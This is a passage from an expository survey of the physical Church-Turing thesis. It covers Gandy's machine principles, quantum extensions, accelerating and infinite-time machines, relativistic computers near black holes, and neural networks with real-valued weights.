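Even if a Turing machine could predict where every planet would be on any given date, there might be no general method for determining whether a system of planets is stable. A system is stable if the planets never exceed some fixed distance, and a prediction for a single date cannot establish that. Similarly, one Turing machine can easily imitate another's steps, but none can determine for every input whether a universal Turing machine ever stops. If anyone could build a universal Turing machine with an unlimited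 tape, the super-bold thesis would therefore be false. The machine would not refute the modest thesis, because it would compute only what Turing machines compute.

Allowing approximation matters for the bold thesis. Piccinini argued that if physical quantities vary continuously, most physical processes turn one uncomputable number into another, which no Turing machine can do. But a machine does not need the exact numbers to approximate the result. For example, to add two lengths to within a millimetre, it needs each length only to within half a millimetre, even if neither is a computable number.

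Church proved in 1940 that no infinite random sequence is computable, so a device that could produce truly random digits forever would refute the bold thesis. Copeland thinks a digital computer attached to such a device would refute the modest thesis too. Shagrir disagrees, because he does not think the computer would be computing the digits.

### From two physical limits to four principles

Gandy restricted Thesis M to discrete, deterministic, mechanical devices. A discrete device works in separate steps, and a device is deterministic if a complete description of its initial state fixes everything it does afterwards. He also assumed that the parts of a device cannot be smaller than some minimum size and that no change can spread faster than light.

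Together these assumptions limit how much can affect any one part during a step. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. If a device takes one nanosecond per step and its parts are cubes at least a millimetre across, at most about 113 million parts can fit within that distance of a given point. This limit stays the same however big the device becomes.

Gandy expressed this idea as four principles in the language of set theory. *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018) illustrates them with the Game of Life. Each cell has eight neighbours. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.

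| Principle | What it requires | In the Game of Life |
|---|---|---|
| I. Form of description | The device has a collection of states and a rule that turns each state into the next | Each state is a grid, and the rules produce the next grid |
| II. Limitation of hierarchy | Parts may consist of smaller parts, but the complexity of this structure has a fixed limit | A list of pairs of cells describes any grid, however large |
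| III. Unique reassembly | Every state consists of a limited number of kinds of part, which fit together in only one way | Overlapping pairs of cells, each cell on or off, fix the whole grid |
| IV. Local causation | What happens to each part depends only on a limited neighbourhood | A cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours |

The grid can be as large as we like, and all its cells change at once, but a Turing machine can still work out the next grid. Suppose three cells in a row are on and all others are off. The table below covers these three cells and the rows just above and below them. Each entry gives a cell's current state, the number of its neighbours that are on, and its next state.

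| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | off, 2 → off | off, 3 → on | off, 2 → off |
| Middle row | on, 1 → off | on, 2 → on | on, 1 → off |
| Lower row | off, 2 → off | off, 3 → on | off, 2 → off |

Every cell farther out has at most one neighbour that is on, so it stays off. The horizontal row becomes a vertical one, and the next step turns it back.

To get this result, a Turing machine writes the grid on its tape row by row, with a border of "off" cells in case the pattern grows. It marks one cell, visits the eight neighbours, and uses its internal state to count those that are on. It then writes the cell's new value in a second copy of the grid farther along the tape and moves on to the next cell. The second copy is necessary because all the new values depend on the old ones. If the machine changed the original as it went along, the upper middle cell would come on too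 early. The upper right cell would then have three neighbours on instead of two, and would wrongly come on. When the second copy is complete, the machine writes it over the first and starts again.

Gandy's proof for devices in general follows a similar plan, but their parts need not lie on a fixed grid. The Turing machine goes through all the limited neighbourhoods in the present state. There are only finitely many kinds of neighbourhood, so a finite table can give the effect of each. The machine looks up these effects and puts the resulting pieces together in the only way they fit. Sieg and John Byrnes published a simpler version of the proof in *An abstract model for parallel computations* (1999). The theorem covers devices with no limit on the number of working parts, including parts that print on the same stretch of tape, so it goes well beyond the textbook exercise of simulating a fixed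 number of Turing machines with one.

The theorem is about which functions a device can compute, not how quickly. Gandy's principles allow every part to produce two new parts at each step, so a device could have 2ⁿ parts after n steps and use them to check 2ⁿ possible solutions at once. In *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) adapt the principles to define a "feasible Gandy machine". They use it to argue that the problems one can feasibly solve are those a Turing machine solves in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. That is a narrower class than the computable functions, so their work does not extend Gandy's theorem to more devices.

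### The theorem and Thesis P

Gandy's theorem is that a device satisfying the four principles computes only computable functions. Like Turing's argument, it needs a premise before it implies anything about the world. That premise, which Gandy called Thesis P, is that every discrete deterministic mechanical device satisfies the principles. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation*, distinguish the theorem from the premise, as Gandy did. Sieg considers Gandy's account of machines as general and convincing as Turing's account of people. Copeland and Shagrir accept the theorem but reject Thesis P.

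Gandy defended the principles by arguing that weakening any of them significantly, in almost any way, would make every function calculable. He seems to have regarded this as absurd. Copeland and Shagrir reply that every function is computable by something with the right resources, as oracle machines illustrate. Their reply seems right. Gandy's observation is a reason to think the theorem needs all four principles, but it is not evidence that they hold in nature.

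Gandy admitted that Thesis P fails for machines that obey Newton's physics. Newton's laws set no maximum speed, so a machine could send messengers at any speed or use perfectly rigid rods of any length. Distant parts could then affect each other within a single step, which violates Gandy's fourth principle, local causation. He left finding a replacement for that principle as an open problem. He also excluded analogue devices, which work with continuous quantities, by counting them as "physical" but not "mechanical". This protects Thesis P from analogue counterexamples but leaves Thesis M unproved for analogue devices.

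#### Machines that keep different time

Another difficulty arises when two machines run at different speeds. Copeland and Shagrir describe two simple machines, one printing only 1s and the other only 0s, that share a tape and each write on the next free square when ready. Suppose that a law of nature makes their timing irregular, so that the second machine has time to print a 0 after the nth 1 if the nth Turing machine halts on a blank tape, and otherwise does not. If Turing machines 2 and 3 halt but 1 and 4 do not, the tape begins 110101. Anyone can read the values of the halting function from this tape by checking which 1s are followed by a 0.

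Each machine on its own can do only what a Turing machine can do, and the pair is discrete and deterministic. But Gandy's principles include no special provision for timing. A finite description of the initial state could include the law the clocks followed if that law were computable, but here the description would have to include infinitely many facts about which machines halt.

The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it "relatively trivial" that a device can produce uncomputable results if the laws of its universe are uncomputable. The timing law is in effect an oracle, and there is no evidence that our universe has such a law. The example still refutes Thesis P as a claim about every conceivable discrete deterministic device. Ordinary networks raise a milder problem because, as Copeland and colleagues point out, Gandy's first principle does not directly apply to asynchronous or probabilistic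 algorithms, even when they compute nothing new. Some proposed relativistic computers also respect Gandy's limits on size and speed but fall outside his theorem, because they can reach a final stage with no stage immediately before it.

### The theorem as a claim about space and time

Gandy's use of set theory makes it hard to see which facts about nature the theorem depends on. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory* (Arrighi and Dowek, 2011) restates it using five assumptions about ordinary three-dimensional space. The paper also describes how dropping any one of these assumptions would let a system decide a set of numbers U that no Turing machine can decide.

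| Assumption | Meaning | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous space | The same states and laws apply everywhere | The cell at position n reverses a stored bit exactly when n is in U |
| Homogeneous time | The laws never change | A cell reverses its bit at step n exactly when n is in U |
| Bounded density of information | A region of finite size has finitely many possible states | One cell stores any whole number and applies an uncomputable function to it in one step |
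| Bounded speed of information | After a fixed time, a region's state depends only on what was within one unit of it | A cell followed by a row of n marks reverses its bit exactly when n is in U |
| Quiescence | Only a finite region is ever active, and the rest of space is in a resting state | The initial state contains a list of all the members of U |

The proof divides space into cubes one unit across. Every cube has the same finite set of possible states, and its next state depends only on its own current state and those of its 26 neighbours. One finite table therefore gives the next state of every cube at every step. Only finitely many cubes are active at any time, so a Turing machine can work through them as it did with the Game of Life.

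### Extending the result to quantum systems

Deutsch had pointed out that a person could simulate a quantum computer with pencil and paper, very slowly, by multiplying matrices. A quantum computer may be much faster than an ordinary one for some problems, but it computes no additional functions. But in 1997 the physicist Michael Nielsen noticed that the basic rules of quantum theory allow processes that quantum computers cannot carry out. The rules require only that a system change in a unitary way, meaning that the change is reversible and keeps the total probability at 1.

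Nielsen's example is an operation on a whole number i and a bit b. It leaves i unchanged and flips b exactly when machine i halts. Doing this twice restores the original bit, so the operation is reversible, and it is also unitary. But anyone who could perform it could solve the halting problem. Arrighi and Dowek explain that Deutsch and Nielsen do not contradict each other, because Deutsch's argument covers only quantum Turing machines, while Nielsen's covers everything quantum theory allows. They looked for physical reasons to rule out Nielsen's operation.

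Arrighi and Dowek had to change Gandy's assumption that a finite region has finitely many states, because even a single qubit, the simplest quantum system, violates it. A qubit has a state of the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² + |β|² = 1, and there are infinitely many such states. But measuring a qubit gives one of only two results. Arrighi and Dowek therefore require that any measurement of a finite region have finitely many possible outcomes, or in mathematical terms, that the region's state space have finitely many dimensions.

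They also require the numbers α and β to come from a system that extends the fractions by finitely many algebraic numbers, such as √2. If α could be any number, its digits could record which machines halt. They think a looser restriction might be enough, as long as all the numbers are computable.

The speed limit needs a new formulation because of entanglement. Measurements on two entangled particles can give correlated results at any distance, although nobody can use this to send a message faster than light. Arrighi and Dowek apply the limit to a region's density matrix, which gives the probabilities of all measurements inside the region. After a fixed time, this matrix may depend only on the earlier density matrix of the region and its immediate surroundings.

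The proof is harder for quantum systems because the density matrices of two separate regions leave out the correlations between them. In the Game of Life, by contrast, if we know what happens to each cell, we know what happens to the whole grid. Arrighi and Dowek therefore use a theorem that Arrighi had proved with Vincent Nesme and Reinhard Werner. It shows that if a system's evolution is unitary and obeys the speed limit, it can be broken down into small operations that each act on a few neighbouring cells. Homogeneity makes these operations the same everywhere, so a Turing machine can carry them out one after another by multiplying finite matrices.

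Nielsen's operation does not meet these conditions. If a single cell stores i, that cell needs infinitely many dimensions, because i can be any whole number. If i is spread over many cells, the bit b depends in a single step on cells that may be arbitrarily far away.

Unitarity is also necessary. Arrighi and Dowek imagine a non-unitary law that replaces every 0 with a random bit. Two of these bits are correlated exactly when the distance between them in cells is in U. Each bit on its own looks like the toss of a fair coin, so the density matrices obey the speed limit. But someone who repeats the process many times and compares pairs of results can find out whether any given number is in U.

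### Whether physics supports the assumptions

Relativity strongly supports the speed limit, but bounded density is more doubtful. In standard quantum theory, even one particle moving along a line has a state space with infinitely many dimensions. Arrighi and Dowek themselves ask whether bounded density is compatible with modern physics, and whether one can divide space into cells without making some directions special.

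Research on quantum gravity gives some reason to think that the density of information is finite. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, discuss the Bekenstein bound, which limits the number N of memory states available to a computer of diameter D and energy E. In units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant are 1, the bound is (ln N)/D ≤ πE. A kilogram of matter in a ball a metre across could therefore store at most about 10⁴³ bits. Borsten and Kim argue that a computer could not store more by using a huge number of kinds of particle, or by using the values of certain background fields, but they rely on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity. They also derive a limit on how much relativity can speed up a computation, which would rule out some of the relativistic computers.

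The Bekenstein bound does not support the restriction on α and β, because a qubit has only two measurement outcomes even if its state involves an uncomputable number. If a law of nature changed each qubit by an amount that depended on such a number, repeated measurements would approximate the number more and more closely, which no Turing machine could do, even with access to random choices. Ruling this out requires assuming that the constants in the relevant laws are computable. Arrighi and Dowek also assume that space is Euclidean. In general relativity, however, matter curves space and time, and the relativistic computers depend on that curvature.

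## Machines that finish infinitely many steps

A Turing machine that simulates another can confirm that the other machine stops, but not that it runs forever. A device that could complete infinitely many steps of the simulation would settle both cases. According to Ord, Bertrand Russell, Ralph Blake and Hermann Weyl independently described a process that could do this in the early twentieth century. Its first step takes one second, and each later step takes half as long as the one before. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, infinitely many steps fit into two seconds. A Turing machine that runs on this schedule is called an accelerating machine, or a Zeno machine, after the Greek philosopher who divided a runner's journey into infinitely many parts.

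To determine whether machine p stops on input x, the accelerating machine writes 0 on a reserved answer square and simulates p on x. If the simulation stops, the accelerating machine changes the 0 to 1; otherwise the 0 stays. After two seconds, the square holds the value of the halting function for p and x. The table assumes that the accelerating machine takes one step to simulate each step of p. Its last column shows a different machine that changes a square at every step.

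| Step | Seconds it takes | Seconds elapsed | Answer if p stops after 4 steps | Answer if p never stops | Square changed at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1 7/8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1 15/16 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All steps | | 2 | 1 | 0 | ? |

This machine doesn't refute the Church–Turing thesis itself, because an effective method must give its result in finitely many steps, not just in a finite time. It would refute the physical thesis if anyone could build it, but if the squares are a centimetre wide, the head has to move faster than light by the 36th step. Ord mentions a design by Brian Davies in which the distances shrink as the steps get faster. But a centimetre halved 110 times is shorter than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, and Ord notes that quantum mechanics seems to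 rule out measuring distances shorter than that.

The physicist Karl Svozil objected that accelerating machines are impossible even in principle, because one could use them to build the self-defeating machine D from the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable. Ord replies that this construction fails because D has to stop when the answer is 0, but a 0 is not final until two seconds have passed, and by then D has no steps left.

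No accelerating machine can determine in every case whether another one will give an answer. Potgieter's *Zeno machines and hypercomputation* counts a machine as giving an answer if its answer square eventually settles on one symbol. If an accelerating machine could always determine this, we could build another that applied the test to itself and kept flipping its answer square for as long as the verdict was "it settles", which would make either final verdict wrong.

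### The state at two seconds

The question mark in the table comes from a puzzle that the philosopher James Thomson published in 1954. Thomson imagined a lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely many times within a finite period. He argued that the lamp cannot be on at the end, because the person always switched it off again after switching it on, and that, for the same kind of reason, it cannot be off either. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that these facts concern only the moments before the end. The lamp could be on or off at two seconds without contradicting them, so the description does not determine which.

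Potgieter shows how this affects a useful calculation. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Suppose an accelerating machine looks for them in batches of a hundred numbers. It writes 0 on the answer square at the start of each batch and changes this to 1 if it finds a pair. If there are only finitely many pairs, the square eventually stays at 0. If there are infinitely many, it keeps changing and has no defined value at two seconds. It might then show 0 as well, so we couldn't use a 0 to determine whether there are finitely or infinitely many pairs.

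Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If the description of an accelerating machine covers only the times before two seconds, it implies nothing about the machine's state afterwards, so the machine has no output. To give it one, we need a principle that connects the steps with what comes after them, such as that an indicator changes only when the machine changes it. But suppose a machine calculates the digits of π and writes each new digit over the previous one. If the square holds a digit at two seconds, that digit can't be the last one the machine wrote, because π has no last digit. The machine must then have written another digit after it, and the square should hold that one instead.

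The halting machine seems to avoid this trouble because it changes its answer square at most once. Müller looks for a principle that would allow the halting machine but exclude the one that writes π. One candidate is that nothing can be the effect of infinitely many causes. Müller objects that a 0 counts as the machine's output only if it is the effect of all the steps, so this principle would exclude the halting machine too. Another candidate is that anything that changes infinitely often must then cease to exist without any effect. Müller finds this ad hoc and says it would also leave the halting machine without an output.

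A weaker principle seems to be enough, namely that if nothing changes a square after some moment before two seconds, it still has the same symbol at two seconds. This determines the symbol on the answer square whether or not p stops. It implies nothing about the square with the digits of π, which keeps changing right up to two seconds, so no contradiction follows. A 0 is also good evidence that p never stops, even if the machine didn't actively produce it, just as a silent smoke alarm is good evidence that there is no smoke because it would have sounded otherwise.

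### A rule for the limit

A model can also define what happens to a square that never settles. *Infinite Time Turing Machines*, by Hamkins and Lewis, develops such a model, which Jeffrey Kidder first defined in 1989. Stage ω comes after all the finite-numbered steps, so no stage comes immediately before it. At that stage the head returns to the first square and the machine enters a special "limit" state. Each square keeps its symbol if that symbol eventually stopped changing, and gets a 1 if it switched between 0 and 1 forever. The machine then continues with steps ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on until the next limit, ω + ω, where the same rule applies.

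With this rule, the twin-prime program gives the right answer, because at stage ω its square holds 1 if there are infinitely many pairs and 0 if there are not. The halting problem for ordinary Turing machines is even easier, since the infinite-time machine only has to simulate the ordinary machine and report "never stops" if the simulation is still running when it enters the limit state.

Hamkins and Lewis prove that their machines can determine the truth of every statement of arithmetic. To check a statement that some number has a property, the machine tries every number in turn, and if the property itself involves all numbers, each trial may take infinitely many steps. The machines can also test whether an infinite ordering of the natural numbers is a well-order, which means that every non-empty collection of its members has a least one. To find the ordering's least member, the machine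 keeps a current guess, and whenever the guess changes, it switches a marker square to 1 and back to 0. If the marker shows 1 at the next limit, the guesses never settled, so there is no least member and the ordering is not a well-order. Otherwise the machine erases the least member and repeats the search on what remains. If it eventually erases everything, the ordering is a well-order.

If one of these machines halts, it does so after countably many steps. Hamkins and Lewis show that a machine still running at the first uncountable stage was in exactly the same condition at some earlier, countable stage and is in a loop it can never leave. These machines cannot solve their own halting problem.

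The limit rule is a convention. A rule that gave every unsettled square a 0 would be just as consistent, and no known physical process follows either rule. Potgieter therefore calls these devices "machines" in name only. Like oracle machines before them, they refute the claim that no definable model is more powerful than the Turing machine, but they do not refute the physical thesis.

### An endless computation in an observer's past

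In general relativity, an observer might learn the result of an infinite search from a computer that never speeds up. Clocks run more slowly where gravity is stronger, and the theory sets no upper limit on the strength of gravity, so two clocks can diverge without limit. In an essay on how such a computer could communicate with its user, Wüthrich (2014) traces the idea to a course that the Hungarian logician István Németi taught at Iowa State University in 1987.

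The design needs a computer whose path through spacetime has infinite proper time, meaning that a clock travelling with the computer would tick forever. It also needs an event that an observer can reach in a finite time by their own clock, and whose causal past contains the computer's whole path. An event's causal past consists of the places and times from which something could reach the event without travelling faster than light. A spacetime with such a path and event is called a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, after the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth.

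The simplest example is artificial. We take flat spacetime, remove one point, and stretch the measure of time near the gap so much that a path towards it becomes infinitely long. An event slightly later than the gap can then have the whole path in its past.

Müller suspects that the dilemma about accelerating machines may extend to relativistic ones. But the observer of a relativistic machine only has to know whether a signal has arrived, and doesn't need to read a final state of the computer. Whether the signal has arrived changes at most once.

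### The design around a rotating black hole

In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, Etesi and Németi place the computer in orbit around a rotating black hole. Such a black hole has two horizons, and nothing that crosses the outer one can return to the region it came from. In their coordinates, the horizons lie at r = m ± √(m² − a²), where m measures the hole's mass and a its angular momentum per unit of mass. If a = 0.8m, for example, they lie at r = 1.6m and r = 0.4m.

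The computer stays outside the black hole on a stable circular orbit, while the observer falls in along a path that misses the ring-shaped singularity. Both are in free fall, so neither feels any acceleration. Pitowsky's earlier design required the observer to accelerate without limit. Etesi and Németi's observer reaches the inner horizon in a finite time, measured on the observer's own clock. Any signal from the computer can arrive by then, even one sent after a trillion years.

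The black hole must rotate or have an electric charge. An observer who falls into one that does neither cannot avoid the singularity, and signals that leave the computer too late do not reach the observer before then.

Etesi and Németi's main example is the question whether the axioms of ZFC contradict each other. If ZFC is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that it cannot prove its own consistency. But a Turing machine can list everything ZFC does prove. Before the observer leaves, the participants agree on a program for doing this and on a coded signal. The computer then repeats three steps:

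1. Derive the next theorem of ZFC.
2. Check whether it is the formula FALSE, which says that something differs from itself.
3. If it is, send the signal and stop. If not, return to step 1.

If no signal has arrived by the time the observer reaches the inner horizon, the observer concludes that ZFC is consistent. A stray flash of light could be mistaken for the signal, but the observer can check for this. From the arrival time, the observer estimates when the computer would have sent the signal, and so which theorems it was deriving then. The observer derives the same theorems with a copy of the program and ignores the signal if none of them is FALSE.

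For any individual yes-or-no question, some Turing machine prints the correct answer. This includes the question of whether ZFC is consistent, although Wüthrich describes it as one that no Turing machine can compute. The design threatens the physical Church-Turing thesis because it also works for the halting problem. For any program p and input x, the computer can run p on x and send a signal if p stops.

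#### Memory and energy

A search that may never end requires unlimited memory and energy, and a computer that never breaks down. Wüthrich calls these assumptions unrealistic but consistent with the known laws of physics. Etesi and Németi ask only what classical general relativity permits, and set aside the contents of our universe.

Turing machines also have an unlimited tape, but a Turing machine needs only a finite part of it for any answer it gives. In the black-hole design, silence shows that p never stops only if the computer could have kept going for as long as necessary, because a computer that had run out of memory would also be silent.

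The black hole must also last. Etesi and Németi acknowledge that black holes are expected to evaporate, which would prevent very late signals from reaching the observer. In *Relativistic Computers and the Turing Barrier*, Németi and Dávid propose to prevent this by continually feeding the hole matter, a remedy that Wüthrich discusses. The people feeding it could also signal to the observer by changing the pattern of feeding. But they would keep finding enough matter only if the accelerating expansion of the universe eventually slowed down.

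#### Blueshifted radiation

The observer receives an endless stretch of the outside world's history in a finite time, so the waves of incoming light arrive closer and closer together. This blueshift increases the light's energy without limit. If the computer sent signals at a steady rate forever, the total energy reaching the observer would be infinite. Etesi and Németi avoid this by having the computer send at most one short message.

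The light from everything else outside the hole is still a problem. Wüthrich points out that it would kill the observer unless its sources faded quickly enough. Etesi and Németi cite a calculation by Lior Burko and Amos Ori that the effects of the radiation at the horizon stay finite, but say that this needs more detailed study.

The message gets shorter the later the computer sends it, so the observer must be able to detect arbitrarily short flashes. Classical physics allows this, but quantum physics may not. Etesi and Németi quote an estimate that a clock that must stay accurate for a time T cannot resolve intervals shorter than about (T × t²)^(1/3), where t is the Planck time, roughly 10⁻⁴³ seconds. If T is one second, this limit is about 10⁻²⁹ seconds. They suggest that the observer could keep retuning the clock as the remaining time gets shorter, but they admit that this fails if no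 interval shorter than the Planck time has any meaning.

Wüthrich considers several ways around the problem. The computer could move away from the hole on a spacecraft, which would stretch its signals and offset the blueshift, but this might take unlimited energy. A messenger could follow the observer into the hole, but an observer who had heard nothing might not know whether a messenger was still on the way. Wüthrich's own proposal uses a pair of entangled particles. The computer would measure one particle if it found a contradiction, and the observer would look for an effect on the other. A theorem of standard quantum mechanics rules out sending messages this way. Wüthrich replies that relativity justifies the theorem's assumptions only for events that light cannot travel between, and leaves open whether the proposal could work.

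The design would fail if there were any fixed limit on how late the computer could send a readable signal. Receiving no signal would then show only that the search had found nothing before that time, which an ordinary computer could establish by running for just as long.

#### The inner horizon

The blueshift also makes the inner horizon unstable. The equations for a rotating black hole assume that the space around it is otherwise empty. In a real black hole, even a tiny disturbance grows without limit near the inner horizon and turns the horizon into a singularity. Taranovsky (2004), in *On Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, expects that in most models an observer would meet a deadly singularity there.

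Etesi and Németi reply that this singularity may be weak enough to survive. They rely on Ori's work from the 1990s, which is mostly about charged holes and depends on some technical assumptions. Ori estimates that crossing the horizon of a hole of ten million solar masses, a million years after the disturbance began, would stretch or squeeze an object by no more than one part in 10⁵⁵. The crossing would then be harmless if the classical picture still holds where the curvature becomes infinite, but Etesi and Németi concede that unknown quantum effects could invalidate that picture.

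The inner horizon is also a Cauchy horizon, which means that a complete description of the outside world at one time does not determine what happens beyond it. Changing the design would not help, because no Malament–Hogarth spacetime has a moment whose complete description determines everything that happens at all other times. Many physicists suspect that such failures of prediction cannot occur in nature, which is called the strong cosmic censorship hypothesis. Taranovsky's version says that Cauchy horizons either do not exist or cannot be crossed alive.

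#### An answer for one person

The observer cannot send a message out through the outer horizon, so nobody who stayed behind learns the result. Etesi and Németi's definition of computing a function requires only that the observer receive the right output. They also choose a path on which the observer has enough energy to leave the black hole for another region of spacetime, at least in the idealised solution. Only the observer and any companions could therefore use the answer. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, whom Wüthrich cites, adds that nobody could repeat the computation.

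Wüthrich thinks a more serious obstacle is knowing when the lack of a signal counts as an answer. Nothing visible marks the inner horizon, because its location depends on the structure of the whole spacetime, and no set of observations can reveal that structure completely. The sky would go dark as the observer passed the horizon, since no more light from outside would arrive, but this would help only if the observer had survived the light before that point. Regular progress reports from the computer would also help, but would bring back the problem of infinite energy.

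### How far such machines could go

If all these objections fail, relativistic computers could do more than solve the halting problem. Welch reports in *The extent of computation in Malament-Hogarth spacetimes* that Hogarth proved a suitable spacetime would let people determine the truth of any statement of arithmetic. One Malament–Hogarth region is enough to decide whether at least one number has a given property that a Turing machine can test. More complicated statements need several linked regions.

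The twin-prime conjecture, for example, says that for every number a there is a pair of twin primes above a. To decide it, we need an endless series of regions, numbered from 0, each in the causal past of the next and all in the past of one final observer. Region 0 searches for a pair above 0. If it finds one, it sends a signal that starts region 1, which searches for a pair above 1, and so on. If any region completes its infinite search without finding a pair, it signals to the final observer that the conjecture is false. If no such signal arrives, the conjecture is true. No part of the system has to send or receive infinitely many signals. We can handle statements with more alternations of "for every" and "there is" by repeating the construction with whole series in place of single regions.

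Welch extends the method to hyperarithmetic questions. These go beyond arithmetic, but a Turing machine can still generate a description of how to build each one from simpler questions. Welch arranges the regions in a tree that follows this description.

Much less is possible around a single rotating black hole. Welch proves that the Etesi–Németi design can answer only questions that a Turing machine could answer by trial and error, where the machine may revise its answer any finite number of times and never indicates which answer is final. The computer would send a signal at each revision, and the observer would rely on the last one to arrive. The observer must be able to receive any finite number of signals for the design to answer all such questions, since a fixed limit would restrict it to only some of the questions.

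Welch also proves that, under the standard mathematical conditions on spacetimes, every spacetime has an upper limit on the complexity of the questions that these arrangements can answer. This is because the arrangements occupy separate regions, and a spacetime has room for only countably many of those. No single limit applies to all spacetimes, because for any set of whole numbers one can define a spacetime whose structure records which numbers are in the set, much as an oracle does. Welch believes that our own universe contains no such regions, which would make its limit zero.

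### What a proof of the physical thesis would need

Nobody can derive the physical thesis from the equations of general relativity alone, because those equations have Malament–Hogarth solutions. Gandy's theorem does not help, since it does not cover computers in these spacetimes. These solutions do not refute the thesis either. The equations have many solutions that probably describe nothing real, and a refutation would need a solution that people could use.

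A proof therefore needs a further premise about spacetime, and strong cosmic censorship is the obvious candidate. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) argues that computers based on classical physics can compute more than Turing machines can only if the spacetime around them has the Malament–Hogarth property.

Taranovsky outlines how such a proof might go. The initial state of a system determines everything that happens up to a Cauchy horizon. One can calculate later states approximately, with a known limit on the error, from a sufficiently precise but finite description of the initial state. So if nobody can cross a Cauchy horizon, any device more powerful than a Turing machine would have to get its advantage from some part of physics other than general relativity. The argument assumes that measurements have only finite accuracy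 and that the constants and fields in the theory are computable.

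## Machines that use infinitely precise quantities or quantum evolution

One real number can store the answer to every halting question. All pairs of a machine and an input can be put in a numbered list. The nth binary digit of the number τ is 1 if the machine in the nth pair stops, and 0 if it runs forever. If the machines in the second, third and fifth pairs stop and those in the first and fourth do not, τ begins 0.01101. Ord calls this number Turing's constant. A device that contained a rod exactly τ metres long, and could measure it as finely as necessary, could answer any halting question without infinitely many steps or a black hole.

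A Turing machine can approach τ from below, although none can print its digits one after another. It starts with every digit at 0, runs all the pairs in parallel, and changes the nth digit to 1 if the nth pair stops. Each digit is eventually correct, but the output never shows which of the remaining zeros are final.

### Neural networks with real-valued weights

In the 1990s the computer scientists Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied what neural networks could compute if their weights were exact real numbers. Their networks have a fixed number of units, each holding a value between 0 and 1. At every step, each unit's new value is a weighted sum of the other values plus a constant, except that totals below 0 become 0 and totals above 1 become 1.

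With whole-number weights, such a network can do no more than a machine with finite memory. With fractions as weights, it has exactly the power of a Turing machine, because the digits of a unit's value can serve as the tape. With arbitrary real weights and enough time, it can answer any family of yes-or-no questions, including the halting problem.

The network gets this extra power by reading answers out of a weight. Suppose a number x stores the answers "yes, no, yes" as digits in base 4, with 3 for yes and 1 for no. Then x = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. One unit calculates 4x − 2 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, which gives the first answer. Other units then remove that digit and shift the rest one place to the left.

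| Stored value x | 4x − 2 | After the cut-off | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55/64 | 1.4375 | 1 (yes) | 4x − 3 = 7/16 |
| 7/16 | −0.25 | 0 (no) | 4x − 1 = 3/4 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 1 (yes) | 4x − 3 = 0 |

Base 4 leaves a gap between the two cases. A number that starts with the digit 1 is at most 1/2, and one that starts with 3 is at least 3/4, so the cut-off always gives exactly 0 or 1. If the weight stores the halting answers this way, the network can answer the nth halting question by reading the nth digit.

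Martin Davis objected that such a network can compute something uncomputable only if someone has put uncomputability into its weights. If all the weights are computable, a Turing machine can calculate the units' values as accurately as it needs to, so the network computes nothing new. A network with an uncomputable weight is an oracle machine whose oracle is encoded in that weight. Davis's objection doesn't refute the theorem, but it means the theorem gives no reason to think anyone could build a hypercomputer.

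The network is also extremely sensitive to errors. Each reading multiplies any error in x by four, so an error of one part in a trillion grows to about 1/4, the width of the gap, after 19 readings. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, describe the extra power as an artefact of unlimited precision and noise-free constants. They report that if the computation has to withstand arbitrarily small disturbances, the extra power disappears, leaving exactly the power of a Turing machine. *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) still lists networks of neurons with real-valued inputs and outputs among the models that exceed Turing's. This is consistent with the robustness result, because the list covers models defined with exact real numbers. Applying the robustness result to nature also requires assuming that no physical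 device is free of disturbances.

### Uncomputable constants of nature

Davis's objection is weaker if the uncomputable number occurs in nature. In a passage that Boker and Dershowitz quote, Kripke considers the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, and the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's. As far as he had heard, physicists could say almost nothing about the mathematical properties of these numbers, even whether they are rational. Their decimal digits might therefore be uncomputable. Kripke says that if time is infinite and energy is unlimited, a machine that measured more and more digits would be "empirically possible", and it would calculate a decimal that no Turing machine can.

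Such a machine would refute the physical thesis, since the function that gives the nth digit would be uncomputable. But like Ord's imagined rod, it would not help anyone with mathematics unless they knew what the digits meant. In *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond the Pure Mathematical*, Joe Shipman (2006) imagines a future theory that would provide this knowledge. The theory would imply that some measurable constant equals a number that mathematicians can define but no Turing machine can compute, such as τ. Measuring the constant would then reveal mathematical facts that ZFC cannot prove, because ZFC cannot settle all of the digits, just as it cannot settle all halting questions. Shipman adds that the evidence for these facts would be physical, not mathematical.

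No current theory has this consequence, and it is not clear that a constant of nature has infinitely many meaningful digits. Hodges points out in *Can quantum computing solve classically unsolvable problems?* that in physics each further digit matters less than the one before, while no finite number of digits affects whether a number is computable. Changing the first billion digits of an uncomputable number leaves it uncomputable. Physicists know the fine-structure constant to about ten digits, which is excellent for physics but gives no evidence either way about whether the constant is computable.

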